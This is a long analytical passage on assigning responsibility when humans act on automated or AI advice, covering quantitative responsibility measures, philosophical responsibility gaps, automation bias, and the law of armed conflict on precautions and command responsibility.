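People judged their own contribution fairly well. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured shares, although they depended more on how good people thought the aid was than on what they had contributed. Participants answered questions about how much they had used the aid and whether they could have managed without it, but not about guilt or blame, so the ratings are hard to compare with the feelings of responsibility that the Brussels researchers measured in cadets.

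Another question did use the word "responsible". Participants rated whether a person aided by the system "remains responsible for the classification process". In the first experiment, the average rating from weak operators was 4.3 out of 7 for the strong aid, although their own share in the model was 12%. People may think someone remains responsible for a job even when a machine does most of it, which would be role responsibility.

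The participants in these experiments were mostly engineering students, who learned after each item whether they had been right. They could look at each rectangle for 30 seconds, so the results provide little evidence about decisions under time pressure.

### The milk tank that wasn't empty

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the measure to an Israeli cheese factory. When one of the factory's 30 milk tanks is empty, a sensor alerts the control room and the operator presses a button to flush the tank with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and signals that a tank is empty when it isn't. If the operator presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk, and about five minutes later the production line starts releasing green cheese products.

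The operator can climb a ladder and look inside the tank, but that takes 15 minutes. It's almost never worth it, for these reasons:

- Each tank runs dry about 4.8 times a day, so there are roughly 3,900 correct alerts for every false one.
- Operators thought they could correctly recall whether a tank held milk nine times in ten. Even when they believe that a tank is full, an alert that it is empty will be right about 99.8% of the time.
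- A needless inspection costs 750 shekels in lost production, and flushing a tank that still holds milk costs 5,040 on average. For an operator who suspects a false alert, inspecting therefore wastes an expected 748 shekels (0.99775 × 750), while obeying loses an expected 11 (0.00225 × 5,040).

The best policy is always to obey. The alert then completely determines what the operator does, so the operator's share is zero.

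Researchers described an incident to five factory staff in which an operator had obeyed a false alert during a busy shift and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator thought the operator in the incident had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The other four, who were the shift supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker, held that operator fully responsible.

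In another scenario, the operator did what they seemed to want and climbed up to check a suspected false alert. The tank really was empty, and the check delayed production by 15 minutes. The quality manager now approved, but the supervisor, the finance chief and the production worker still held the operator responsible for the lost 750 shekels. An operator in this factory could be blamed both for trusting the machine and for doubting it, which comes close to making the operator a moral crumple zone.

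The shift supervisor in the first scenario did have an argument that the calculation leaves out, which is that the operator could have called to ask. The supervisor had filled that tank half an hour earlier and was elsewhere in the factory. The model includes only two choices, obeying the alert and climbing the ladder. But calling about every alert would lose money. At 750 shekels for 15 minutes, a 30-second call costs 25 shekels, while obeying an ordinary alert risks about 1.30. To justify a call, the operator would need some reason to put the chance of a false alert above 0.5%, such as knowing that someone had just filled the tank. The scenario doesn't say whether the operator knew this.

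Douer and colleagues call these responses anecdotal because they had only one person in each job. A laboratory study, *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022), gives them some support. In it, 30 students did the inspection task while 30 others watched. Those doing the task tended to blame bad results on the system more than on their own limits. The observers gave too little weight to the system's abilities when judging how responsible the other person was. The two groups still gave broadly similar ratings of the person's share of responsibility, so the difference was much smaller than in the factory.

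Observers may also judge people and machines differently when their contributions are the same. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports that participants assigned more causality and blame to a human than to an AI that had made the same decision. They assigned less to the human user when the scenario also included a developer. A calculated share might help to correct such judgements, but only if it measures what the operator actually contributed.

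### A coin toss scores one

An operator who decides every engagement by tossing a coin scores 1, the highest possible share, because nobody can predict the toss from the machine's output. The formula measures how independent the operator's decisions are of that output, regardless of whether the operator's judgement is good.

The formula counts only the part of the operator's actions that the machine's output doesn't already predict, so it gives equally odd scores in other cases. An operator who always did the opposite of what the machine recommended would score 0, because anyone who knew the recommendation could predict the action. An operator who examined every case alone, with excellent sources, and always reached the same correct answer as an excellent machine would also score 0, as would a colleague who approved everything unread. If the machine began to fail, the first of these two would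 catch its errors and the second would not, but until then their scores would be the same.

The Swedish ambulance trial shows that this matters in practice. We can roughly estimate the dispatchers' share by treating every choice as one between two patients. When the software's advice was hidden, dispatchers happened to agree with it 54.0% of the time, so their share was *h*(0.540), or more than 0.99. When they could see the advice, they followed it 80.9% of the time, and their share was *h*(0.809), or about 0.70.

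| | Dispatcher's share | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Advice hidden | 0.99 or more | 62.5% |
| Advice shown | about 0.70 | 68.3% |
| Advice always followed | 0 | 72.2% |

Here, patients would have fared best under the arrangement where the dispatcher contributed nothing. An organisation that used the share as a target, perhaps to prove that people were in control, would have pushed its dispatchers towards worse decisions. The share is more useful as a warning. If it is close to zero, the organisation shouldn't call the operator a safeguard without other evidence, such as a drill with planted errors.

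### When time runs out

According to Douer and Meyer, the operator can contribute equally to the outcome whether the system requires approval or allows a veto, because the same objects get engaged in both cases if the operator always reaches a decision.

*Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making* (Saad and Meyer, 2025) reports an experiment with 400 participants, who contributed less to the outcome when they supervised a machine that made the decisions than when the machine only advised them. Being told that the machine decides may itself make people more passive.

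The equality also fails if the operator runs out of time, which the basic model ignores. Take the first operator in the worked example, who engages 95% of labelled targets and 2% of other objects, and suppose that in a random half of all cases the deadline passes before the operator has decided. Under the approval rule, missed cases end without an engagement, so the system engages only 47.5% of labelled targets. Under the veto rule it engages 97.5% of them. In both cases it engages 1% of the other objects. The same formula now gives these shares:

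| | Operator always decides in time | Operator misses half the deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Approval needed | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Veto possible | 0.23 | 0.14 |

The veto figure makes sense, because an operator who often fails to answer has less influence. But under the approval rule, the operator's share more than doubles even though the operator decides half as many cases. Missed deadlines make the action harder to predict from the machine's label, and the formula counts that unpredictability as the operator's contribution. For urgent work, this flaw is more serious than the coin-toss problem, because far more operators run out of time than toss coins.

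The basic model also assumes that conditions are stable, so that the operator is as able at the end of a shift as at the start. *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer, 2023) presents a model for changing situations, based on how strongly the machine's output changes the operator's decision. A machine has to be very sensitive to have much influence, and even then it is unlikely to sway an operator who is also very sensitive. But if fatigue or something else reduces the operator's ability, the operator's responsibility can drop sharply, which Saad and Meyer call a "Responsibility Cliff".

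The inspection experiment suggests how large such a drop could be. With the strong aid, the predicted share was 47% for a strong operator and 12% for a weak one. If fatigue reduced a strong operator to the weak one's level during a night shift, the share would fall by about three-quarters while the job description stayed the same. Haste could have a similar effect, since it also lowered the luggage screeners' sensitivity.

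The operator's contribution may also depend on when they see the advice. *Aided Decision Processes in Dynamic Events* (2025) describes an experiment in which people made a series of linked decisions with a decision-support system. Most made up their minds at the first stage, and using the system typically made them slower. An operator might therefore contribute a lot to the first decision in an emergency and very little to later ones, a difference that would not show up in an average over the whole event.

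### Judging a single decision

An inquiry usually examines one decision, such as the order to fire on a particular aircraft. The original formula can't be applied here because it needs a long record to estimate how predictable the operator is. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) replace it with two scores for a single past event. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the operator, and the other estimates how reasonable the action was.

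In one example, an alarm system has to detect a signal that is present 20% of the time. It raises an alarm, but the operator's own reading strongly suggests there is no signal, so the operator rejects the alarm. The signal turns out to be real.

The first score compares three estimates of the chance that the signal was there. Someone with only the alarm would have put it at 72%, and someone with only the operator's reading at 1%. Combining the two correctly gives 8%. Douer and Meyer then measure how far the combined estimate lies from each of the others, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is 0.58 from the alarm-only estimate and 0.16 from the reading-only estimate, so

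operator's share of the information = 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.16), or about 79%.

The second score depends on the points assigned to each result. A correct decision earns 10 points, a false acceptance loses 10 and a missed signal loses 20. With an 8% probability of a real signal, accepting the alarm has an expected value of 0.08 × 10 − 0.92 × 10, or about −8.4 points. Rejecting it has an expected value of 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 20 = 7.6. Rejecting was therefore the better choice and scores 100% for reasonableness, even though it missed a real signal, as it would 8% of the time.

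Keeping the two scores separate is a clear improvement. This operator supplied most of the information and chose sensibly, while a coin-tosser would get no credit for being unpredictable. Under this method, the dairy operator would also be cleared of acting unreasonably.

The precision of Douer and Meyer's scores for how reasonable an action is is partly illusory. They calculate each score by raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of minus the action's shortfall in expected value compared with the best action. Accepting the alarm falls short by 16 points, and *e*⁻¹⁶ is practically zero. If the same payoffs were recorded in units of ten points, the shortfall would be 1.6, and accepting the alarm would score *e*⁻¹·⁶, or about 20%. Changing the units shouldn't make an action more reasonable. The best action always scores 100%, but the other scores mean little unless someone can justify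 the scale.

The information score has a different weakness. It assumes that the operator combined the evidence correctly, so it shows what the operator's reading should have contributed, not necessarily what it did. An inquiry would also have to decide what the operator knew. On the Vincennes, the correct altitude was on the air-warfare adviser's console, but he didn't look at it. His advice seems much more reasonable if investigators count only the false report he had heard than if they count the altitude on his console.

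It would also matter whether the operator had time to look, but neither score includes time. Douer and Meyer leave it to future work, as they did in the original model. Until someone adds it, an inquiry has to establish separately how many seconds the operator had and how long a check would have taken.

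## Who deserves the blame when a shared decision goes wrong?

After an inquiry establishes how many seconds the operator had, it must still decide whether anyone deserves blame. Philosophers usually hold that people deserve blame only if they had both knowledge and control. Matthias writes in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people must know the particular facts surrounding what they do and be able to choose freely among suitable alternatives.

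Time pressure mostly limits what operators know, because they can reject a recommendation in a second but need longer to find out whether they should. Operators who are on the loop, meaning the system acts unless they veto it, also lose control if the time for a veto runs out before they decide. Machine advice can add to what operators know, but if they can't check it, they don't know whether to follow it.

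### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias starts with ordinary machines. The manufacturer states in a manual how the machine will behave, and an operator who uses it accordingly takes over control, and responsibility along with it. If the machine behaves in some other way, the manufacturer is responsible. Machines that learn upset this arrangement, according to the following argument:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough knowledge and control of its behaviour.
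2. A learning machine changes its own rules while it is in use.
3. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can therefore fully predict or control what it does.
4. So for some of the harm it causes, it is not fair to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias gives the example of a vehicle on Mars that learns which kinds of ground are hard to cross. If it drives into a hole, the operator can point out that no one on Earth told it to go there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. Matthias also describes a simpler vehicle that a technician steers by radio from Earth. Signals take 20 minutes to arrive, so no one would blame the technician if this vehicle fell into a hole during a sandstorm. The simpler vehicle doesn't learn, which suggests that lack of time alone can excuse an operator.

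Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and considers three candidates for blame. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong people, and they can't control what it learns after they hand it over. The commander who sent it into battle accepted a risk, much like the risk of firing artillery that may miss its target. But Sparrow thinks it is unfair to blame the commander if the weapon really chooses its own targets. And punishing the machine makes no sense because it can't suffer.

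He adds the premise that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise, he says, we treat our enemies like vermin. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

Sparrow thinks that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem only for a while. As combat speeds up, people will often have too little time to decide, and once one country fields weapons that can attack without approval, others will have a strong incentive to do the same. A version of the problem also arises when a person makes the final decision. He describes a fighter pilot whose screen shows software's guesses about which aircraft are hostile. If a guess is wrong and the pilot fires, it's unclear whether the pilot is to blame.

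The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado were in much the same position. But premise 3 doesn't fit their case well, because tests had already revealed this kind of error. Even if the crew had a good excuse, others may not have.

### Four gaps instead of one

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that the debate focuses too much on blame. They distinguish four responsibility gaps, which the earlier cases can illustrate.

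| Gap | What is missing | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame and has no legitimate excuse | A crew fires on a friendly jet after an error they couldn't detect |
| Moral accountability | The ability to explain one's reasons to other people | A dispatcher can't tell a colleague why the software flagged a call |
| Public accountability | An explanation from a public body to citizens | The public learns years later that Maven played a part in a strike |
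| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the ability and will to fulfil it | An army knows its system misclassifies aircraft but doesn't train crews for it |

Blame can be hard to assign even without learning machines. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that companies and bureaucracies have long produced harm through many small contributions, none of which seems bad enough to blame anyone for. This is known as the problem of many hands. AI adds more contributors and makes it harder to see what each one did.

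Closing one gap can leave the others open. If the dispatcher's software displayed the reasons for its alert, the dispatcher could explain the alert to a colleague, but a city that kept the software secret would still owe its residents an explanation. The culpability gap may also depend on the active-responsibility gap. If the army had trained Patriot crews to expect misclassified aircraft, a crew that fired without considering that possibility would have had a weaker excuse.

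### "Someone chose to use it"

Several philosophers deny that there is a gap in blame. In reply to Sparrow, Johannes Himmelreich argues that a commander may not control a particular harm but does control the risk of it, by deciding whether, where and for how long to use the weapon (described in Oimann and Tollon, *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*).

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also hold that there are no responsibility gaps, because either no one is to blame for the harm, as with other accidents, or the blame belongs indirectly to designers, engineers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real problem is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) use the term "control gap" for a shortfall between the control an agent exercises and the control it morally ought to have.

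Most of the combat and dispatch cases seem to go back to human choices, such as where to set the alert threshold, what rules of engagement to write or how many reviewers to employ. An AIhub article argues more generally that what looks like an AI system's decision always goes back to goals and permissions that people chose. Calling the behaviour "autonomous" then seems to explain a failure without identifying anyone responsible for it.

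But someone can choose to take a risk without deserving blame for the result. An ambulance service that adopts a well-tested alert knows that the alert will sometimes be wrong. If a patient dies after one of these errors, the service took a reasonable risk and had bad luck. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recount, the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare such cases to the collapse of a bridge whose builders took every reasonable precaution. People accept that no one is to blame, provided that the builders kept the risk as low as was technically feasible and spread it fairly.

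Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this argument skips the hardest question, which is what reasonable care means for AI. Engineers know what it means for a bridge but are still working it out for AI. This is a good objection, but it applies more to some systems than to others. A dispatch centre can compare errors on calls with and without alerts. It's much harder to say what adequate testing would be for a targeting system that has to work against a new enemy in a new place.

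In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, which they call a "blank check". This would give victims' families someone to hold to account, and it might make a general more careful about approving the weapon. But accepting blame in advance doesn't show that the general deserves it. If the general took every reasonable precaution, punishing them would still be like punishing the builder of the sound bridge.

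### Air France Flight 447

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the person nearest a technical system takes the blame when something goes wrong. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, it protects the system at that person's expense.

One of Elish's cases is the crash of Air France Flight 447, which was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in June 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, and suddenly they had to do it at night with unreliable speed readings. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The plane fell into the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

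The pilots made a serious mistake. But the automation had flown the plane while conditions were easy and handed it over when they became hard. The stall warning was also confusing, because it stopped when the measured speed became very low and could start again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Elish worries that calling the accident pilot error draws attention away from the people who designed, bought and regulated such a system.

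Organisations don't always treat their operators this way. The American military punished no one for the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns. Both cases look more like a responsibility gap than a moral crumple zone, at least if someone higher up deserved blame. The cheese factory, where some colleagues blamed the operator either way, is closer to a moral crumple zone.

### The machine as an excuse

Others worry that people will use the machine to avoid blame they deserve. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) calls this a "moral car wash", in which confidence scores and layers of computation let military leaders see violence as technically authorised instead of as their own decision. Leaders can also plead that they knew too little or had too little control, leaving subordinates, such as the operator, to take the blame for the same failure.

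There is some evidence that people defer to machines to protect themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools could predict a defendant's behaviour but preferred to use them because doing so lowered their professional risk. Doctors may face similar pressure from NarxCare, a system that advises on prescriptions. If they depart from its recommendations, they may be flagged as overprescribers and, in the worst case, lose their licence. People in these positions may follow the machine without trusting it, because being wrong with it is safer for them than being wrong alone.

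An operator who expects to share the blame might also take less care. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes this worry and reports a relevant experiment. Eighty-one Australian military cadets played gunners protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, sometimes with a gun and sometimes with a phone or camera. Their orders were to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

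The labels made no detectable difference to whether the cadets shot. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets relied on what they saw. That counts against the idea that soldiers will use any machine output as an excuse. But the labels only named objects and didn't recommend shooting, and the cadets could see the stranger for themselves. Someone approving a target from a list may have no other information. In Salatino's experiments, participants felt only slightly less responsible when an AI advised them.

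### How observers divide the blame

How much protection the machine gives an operator also depends on whom other people blame. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about fatal accidents involving cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When only one had made an error, participants put more blame on that one, whether human or machine. When both had made an error, they blamed the machine less. This is bad for operators, because observers may well see two errors when a machine gives wrong advice and the operator fails to correct it.

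Many people are, however, willing to judge machines morally. In 2019, Bertram Malle and colleagues published three surveys about a missile strike that would stop terrorists but put a child at risk. The decision fell to a human pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone. 72% of participants were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI, and 51% about the drone. More than 80% of those who were comfortable thought the machine should launch the missile, and more than 80% thought the pilot should. But participants blamed the pilot and the machines differently, apparently because they saw only the pilot as part of a chain of command that could justify the decision.

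The more recent *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* likewise found that participants blamed humans more than AI, but blamed the user less when the scenario included a developer. An inquiry that names only the operator and the machine may therefore lead people to blame the operator too much. All these studies used written scenarios, so they don't show how an investigator would judge after months with the evidence.

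Killoran and Park (2026) argue in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* that blaming the machine can still be useful. They agree that an AI can't be morally responsible and that blaming it can shield an institution, but they think complaints can help show what went wrong. "I don't know how it works" suggests that people needed a better explanation of the system. "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests that the system took too much authority away from them. "It should never allow that to happen" suggests that it broke a moral or safety rule people care about. Killoran and Park offer no test of whether these complaints identify the right cause, so an investigator should treat them as leads.

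### Not looking, and looking but deferring

Whether the operator deserves blame depends partly on what they did with the evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues think that weak automation bias, in which the operator never consults the contrary evidence, resembles negligence, because the operator meant no harm but should have known better, given their job and the evidence available.

Evidence is within reach, in their sense, only if someone with the right expertise could recognise without unreasonable effort that it contradicts the machine. Bad design or an excessive workload can put technically available evidence out of reach. By this standard, the altitude on the Vincennes adviser's console was within reach. He was relying on a colleague's report rather than the machine, but the same reasoning applies. The crew that shot down the Tornado had nothing comparable to consult, so they weren't negligent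 in this sense.

In strong automation bias, the operator sees the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues regard this as a different fault, epistemic deference, in which the operator treats the machine's judgement as better than their own just because it comes from the machine. One of their examples is a radiologist who sees two warning signs of cancer but sends the patient home because the software called the growth benign. The radiologist has the necessary facts but gives up the duty to judge the particular case. Jovchevski and colleagues think a fatal error of this kind is morally more troubling than the same error by a machine that people had openly allowed to decide alone.

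One objection is that strong automation bias may be rare, because people who defer are often unsure of themselves and have good reason to trust the machine more. Jovchevski and colleagues answer with an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which participants decided whether to cooperate with another player. Of those who had judged the other player very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% when an AI encouraged it. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. This shows that people can go against their own judgement because advice is labelled "AI", but the stakes were low and nobody's job was to catch the AI's mistakes.

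Deferring can also be the better bet. Suppose that a yes-or-no question has two possible answers, that the machine is right with probability *a* and the operator with probability *h*, and that their errors are independent. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so

chance that the machine is right = *a*(1 − *h*) / (*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)).

If a machine is right 95% of the time, an operator is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, then when they disagree on a yes-or-no decision, the chance that the machine is right is 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.04), or about 83%. An operator who knows these figures and has no time to learn more should usually defer if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and it would be odd to call deferring a moral failure.

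Average accuracy is not a good guide when the operator has unusually strong evidence or knows that the machine is weak in this kind of case. A dispatcher who hears the supposedly unconscious patient talking is almost certainly right about that call, however accurate they are on average. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a loan officer who defers to software even though its training data included too few people with the applicant's kind of income. Strong automation bias therefore seems most blameworthy when the operator has a specific reason to think the machine is wrong this time, and least blameworthy when they have only a vague doubt.

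### When there was no time to check

Jovchevski and colleagues don't count an error as automation bias if the operator had no time to check. In the case of Lavender, they say that to the extent that the Israeli reviewers lacked time, wrongful killings were due to "wrongful use or malicious misuse" of the system. The IDF denies that its reviews worked this way.

They don't say who is then at fault, but whoever decided how fast the work had to go is an obvious candidate. Filler similarly argues that as people become less able to react in time, responsibility shifts to those who write the rules of engagement, set limits on the system and authorise its use. He compares this to a ship's captain, who is responsible for a negligent collision even if asleep when it happened. If a commander demands 50 approvals a day from an officer who can properly review ten, and the targets are fixed buildings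 that could wait, the commander should get most of the blame for a missed error.

Blame is harder to assign in the Tornado case, because no commander chose the crew's one-minute deadline, and waiting could have killed the crew if the missile had been real. The people responsible for the rules of engagement, the classification criteria and the missing communications equipment had far more time to think, so they had less excuse than the crew.

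Even so, some of them may have faced the same dilemma on a larger scale. Holding the battery back until its equipment arrived could have left troops exposed to Iraqi missiles. Filler points out that there are also moral objections to refusing to use a system that could protect people. If commanders weighed that danger honestly and did what they could about the missing equipment, sending the battery may have been a reasonable risk. Failing to warn crews about the known misclassifications is harder to excuse, because a warning would not have delayed the deployment.

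The rule about tempo should therefore change so that blame goes to those who could have given the operator more time, a quicker check or a safer rule, and had no good reason not to. Sometimes no one fits that description. In the flood example, the centre sends boats by a pre-agreed rule after the levee breaks, and one might go down a blocked street while someone drowns. If the centre had tested the rule and had no warning of the blockage, it doesn't deserve blame, although it still owes the family an explanation. It does deserve blame if two crews had already reported the blockage and no one acted.

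### Between developer and user

Some of the people with time to prevent these errors fit an AI system into an organisation's existing equipment and procedures, rather than developing or operating it. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) call them integrators in *Integrators at War*. They help specify what the system should do, oversee testing, connect it to other sources of information and train its users. Hardly anyone notices integrators who do this well, and when something goes wrong, people tend to overlook them again and blame "design faults" or "user error".

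Müller and colleagues illustrate the point with Japanese naval codes in the Second World War. The way people use a mathematically sound code can still reveal its secrets. In 1942, the Japanese kept using the same codeword for Midway, which helped American codebreakers discover where Japan planned to attack. Better procedures and training might have prevented this without any change to the code.

Several of the failures in emergency and military work seem to come from how the systems were set up. The wrong risk scores in Allegheny County came from a faulty connection between the records and the model, and the Vincennes's display system left altitude off the large screens. Whoever configures a system may also choose the alert threshold, how long the operator has to veto a decision, and what happens if the operator doesn't answer. These choices largely determine whether the operator can have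 enough knowledge and control to deserve blame.

*Integrators at War* deals with advice to leaders on whether to start a war, a decision they don't have to make in seconds. Integrators working on such advice have few past decisions to learn from and can rarely find out whether the advice was right. Integrators who work on urgent systems usually have an easier task, because a hospital can confirm whether a patient had a cardiac arrest and an air force knows which jets were its own. They therefore have less excuse for not running drills with planted errors.

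But integrators may have little power. Müller and colleagues warn that senior officers and politicians can overrule them, and that outside consultants may lose their jobs for objecting, so some will keep quiet. They recommend special training, clear standards for the role and regular discussions with users. They also set out ten "pillars" of responsible integration, from the first specification to a plan for emergencies. No one has shown that following the pillars reduces errors, but written standards would at least make it easier to tell whether an integrator had neglected a duty.

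Blaming integrators by default would only create another moral crumple zone. If integrators found during testing that operators needed 40 seconds for a check but would have only 20, they should have reported it. If they reported this and a senior official fielded the system anyway without a good reason, the official deserves the blame.

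## What does the law require of operators, commanders, suppliers and states?

Legal responsibility depends on who had a duty, to whom they owed it and what someone can prove. An official who ignores an integrator's warning may deserve blame without having broken any law, and a state can owe compensation for a strike even if no soldier committed a crime. Different bodies of law govern a targeting cell and an ambulance centre, so a rushed approval has different legal consequences in each.

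### Everything feasible

The main rule for attacks is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. People who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. They must also take feasible precautions to reduce harm to civilians, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. If they are unsure about a building that normally serves civilians, such as a school, they must presume that it still does. The United States, Israel and Iran never ratified the protocol, but most states and lawyers regard the basic duty of precaution as customary law, which binds these three countries too.

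States usually define "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. The time available is one of those circumstances. The crew of the Vincennes had time to check the aircraft's altitude, but not to spend ten minutes identifying it.

The duty also covers the planners, so a shortage of time at the last step doesn't settle whether an army complied. If a building was on a target list for weeks, someone could have obtained a recent image in that time. In 2000, a committee reviewing NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the international tribunal's prosecutor called the duty "high but not absolute" and said that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence. By that standard, an army that gives one reviewer a thousand fixed targets in a day may break the rule even if the reviewer does everything possible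 in the 1.4 minutes available for each. The army could reply that a slower campaign would have led to more deaths, and the definition allows that argument.

The law therefore sets no minimum time for approving a target. Approval in 20 seconds is lawful if more time would have revealed nothing or if waiting was too dangerous. It is probably unlawful if another minute was available and would have exposed a mistake.

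The same test applies when an army speeds up its procedures. Chris Jenks, a law professor writing in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, describes an American exercise in 2020 that cut the time from detecting a threat to launching a response from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. The army lost no safeguard if the time saved had been spent passing coordinates between offices, but it removed a previously feasible precaution if that time included the only check of a second intelligence source.

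Article 57 requires officers to verify the target, and a recent photograph can help them do that even if they don't know how the targeting software works. Responsible Statecraft's opinion article *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* therefore goes too far in arguing that an officer who approves an AI-generated target verifies nothing because no one can inspect the reasons behind the recommendation. The argument is much stronger when everything the officer sees comes from the same system.

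### What an individual must have known

Breaking the rule on precautions is not automatically a war crime. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor must prove that the accused attacked civilians intentionally, or launched an attack knowing that it would cause them clearly excessive harm. An honest mistake about the target is a defence if it means the accused lacked that intent or knowledge. For attacks on civilians, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness, but not negligence.

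Jovchevski and colleagues compare an operator's failure to look at contrary evidence to negligence, which is seldom enough for a war crime. An operator who sees signs that a building is a clinic, thinks it probably is one and approves the strike anyway is more likely to be convicted, at least by a court that accepts recklessness. But the prosecutor has to prove what the operator understood, which can't be done with a log of clicks.

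A case without AI shows how much depends on this mental element. In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The American military's own investigation found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but concluded that they had not committed a war crime because they didn't know they were attacking a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative punishments and none faced criminal charges.

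National military law can punish less serious faults. In the American forces, for instance, neglecting a duty can be punished as dereliction. That could apply to an operator who skipped a required check, but is unlikely to apply to one who followed a procedure that didn't require a check.

### When the commander answers

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of crimes they did not order or want. The International Criminal Court's version applies to commanders who knew or should have known that forces under their effective control were committing or about to commit crimes, and who failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish those crimes.

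Jenks imagines a commander with two systems, a piloted aircraft and one that uses AI. Both mistake schools for command posts. The commander learns of this but sends both out again, and they keep hitting the wrong buildings. In his view, the commander is criminally liable if the commander knew or should have known that using either system would violate the law, and could have stopped it but didn't.

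This seems right morally, but the doctrine of command responsibility may not extend that far. It requires a crime by a subordinate. A machine can't commit one, and an operator who honestly believed its recommendation may not have committed one either. A prosecutor could charge the commander directly for sending the system out again, but would then have to prove intent, knowledge or perhaps recklessness, not just that the commander should have known. The doctrine may therefore help least when everyone below the commander made an honest mistake, which is the situation that worries people most.

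It's also hard to say what a commander should have foreseen. Jenks describes a weapon that updates its own library of targets after the official review and may learn the wrong lesson from an enemy's tricks. Its developers will have decided how much risk it should take, possibly without consulting the officer who uses it. He therefore raises an idea from another lawyer, Geoff Corn, who would extend criminal liability to procurement. People who test a weapon would be liable if they knew or should have known that it could mistake a school for a command post, and failed to limit that risk when they could have.

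Tests had revealed Patriot's misclassifications before the war. The people who received those results and fielded the system without training crews for the problem would be better candidates for liability than the testers. Jenks thinks no one should be criminally liable for an error that no one could have foreseen, as is already the case for human errors in war.

### A state can be responsible without a guilty soldier

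Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Armed forces are part of the state, so their conduct counts as the state's even when they exceed their orders. No one has to identify a guilty individual, and an inquiry can find that old images, missing staff and a procedure that left no time for checks together meant the state did not do everything feasible.

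A state that took every feasible precaution may owe nothing, however severe the harm. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake always excuses a state that attacks civilians.

These duties are hard to enforce because states owe them mainly to one another. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over Flight 655, but the 1996 settlement ended the case without a judgment. Some of the victims' families also sued the American government and companies that had helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a US federal appeals court threw out the claims because American law shields the government from suits over combat activities, and the court extended that protection to the companies.

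Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, quoted in Invezz's *Anthropic-Pentagon clash raises key question*, thinks the law still applies when AI is involved but becomes harder to use, partly because of the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that responsibility is hard to assign. He suggests that digital logs could help, although their practical value is still poorly understood. The logs would have to record what the operator saw and for how long, as well as the approval itself.

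### American policy

Governments have added policies to these general rules. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve every attack, and it sets no minimum time for a decision. It binds Pentagon staff and gives victims no legal claim. A weapon that points out possible targets to its operator counts as semi-autonomous, but it's less clear that the directive covers separate planning software that only produces a list of targets.

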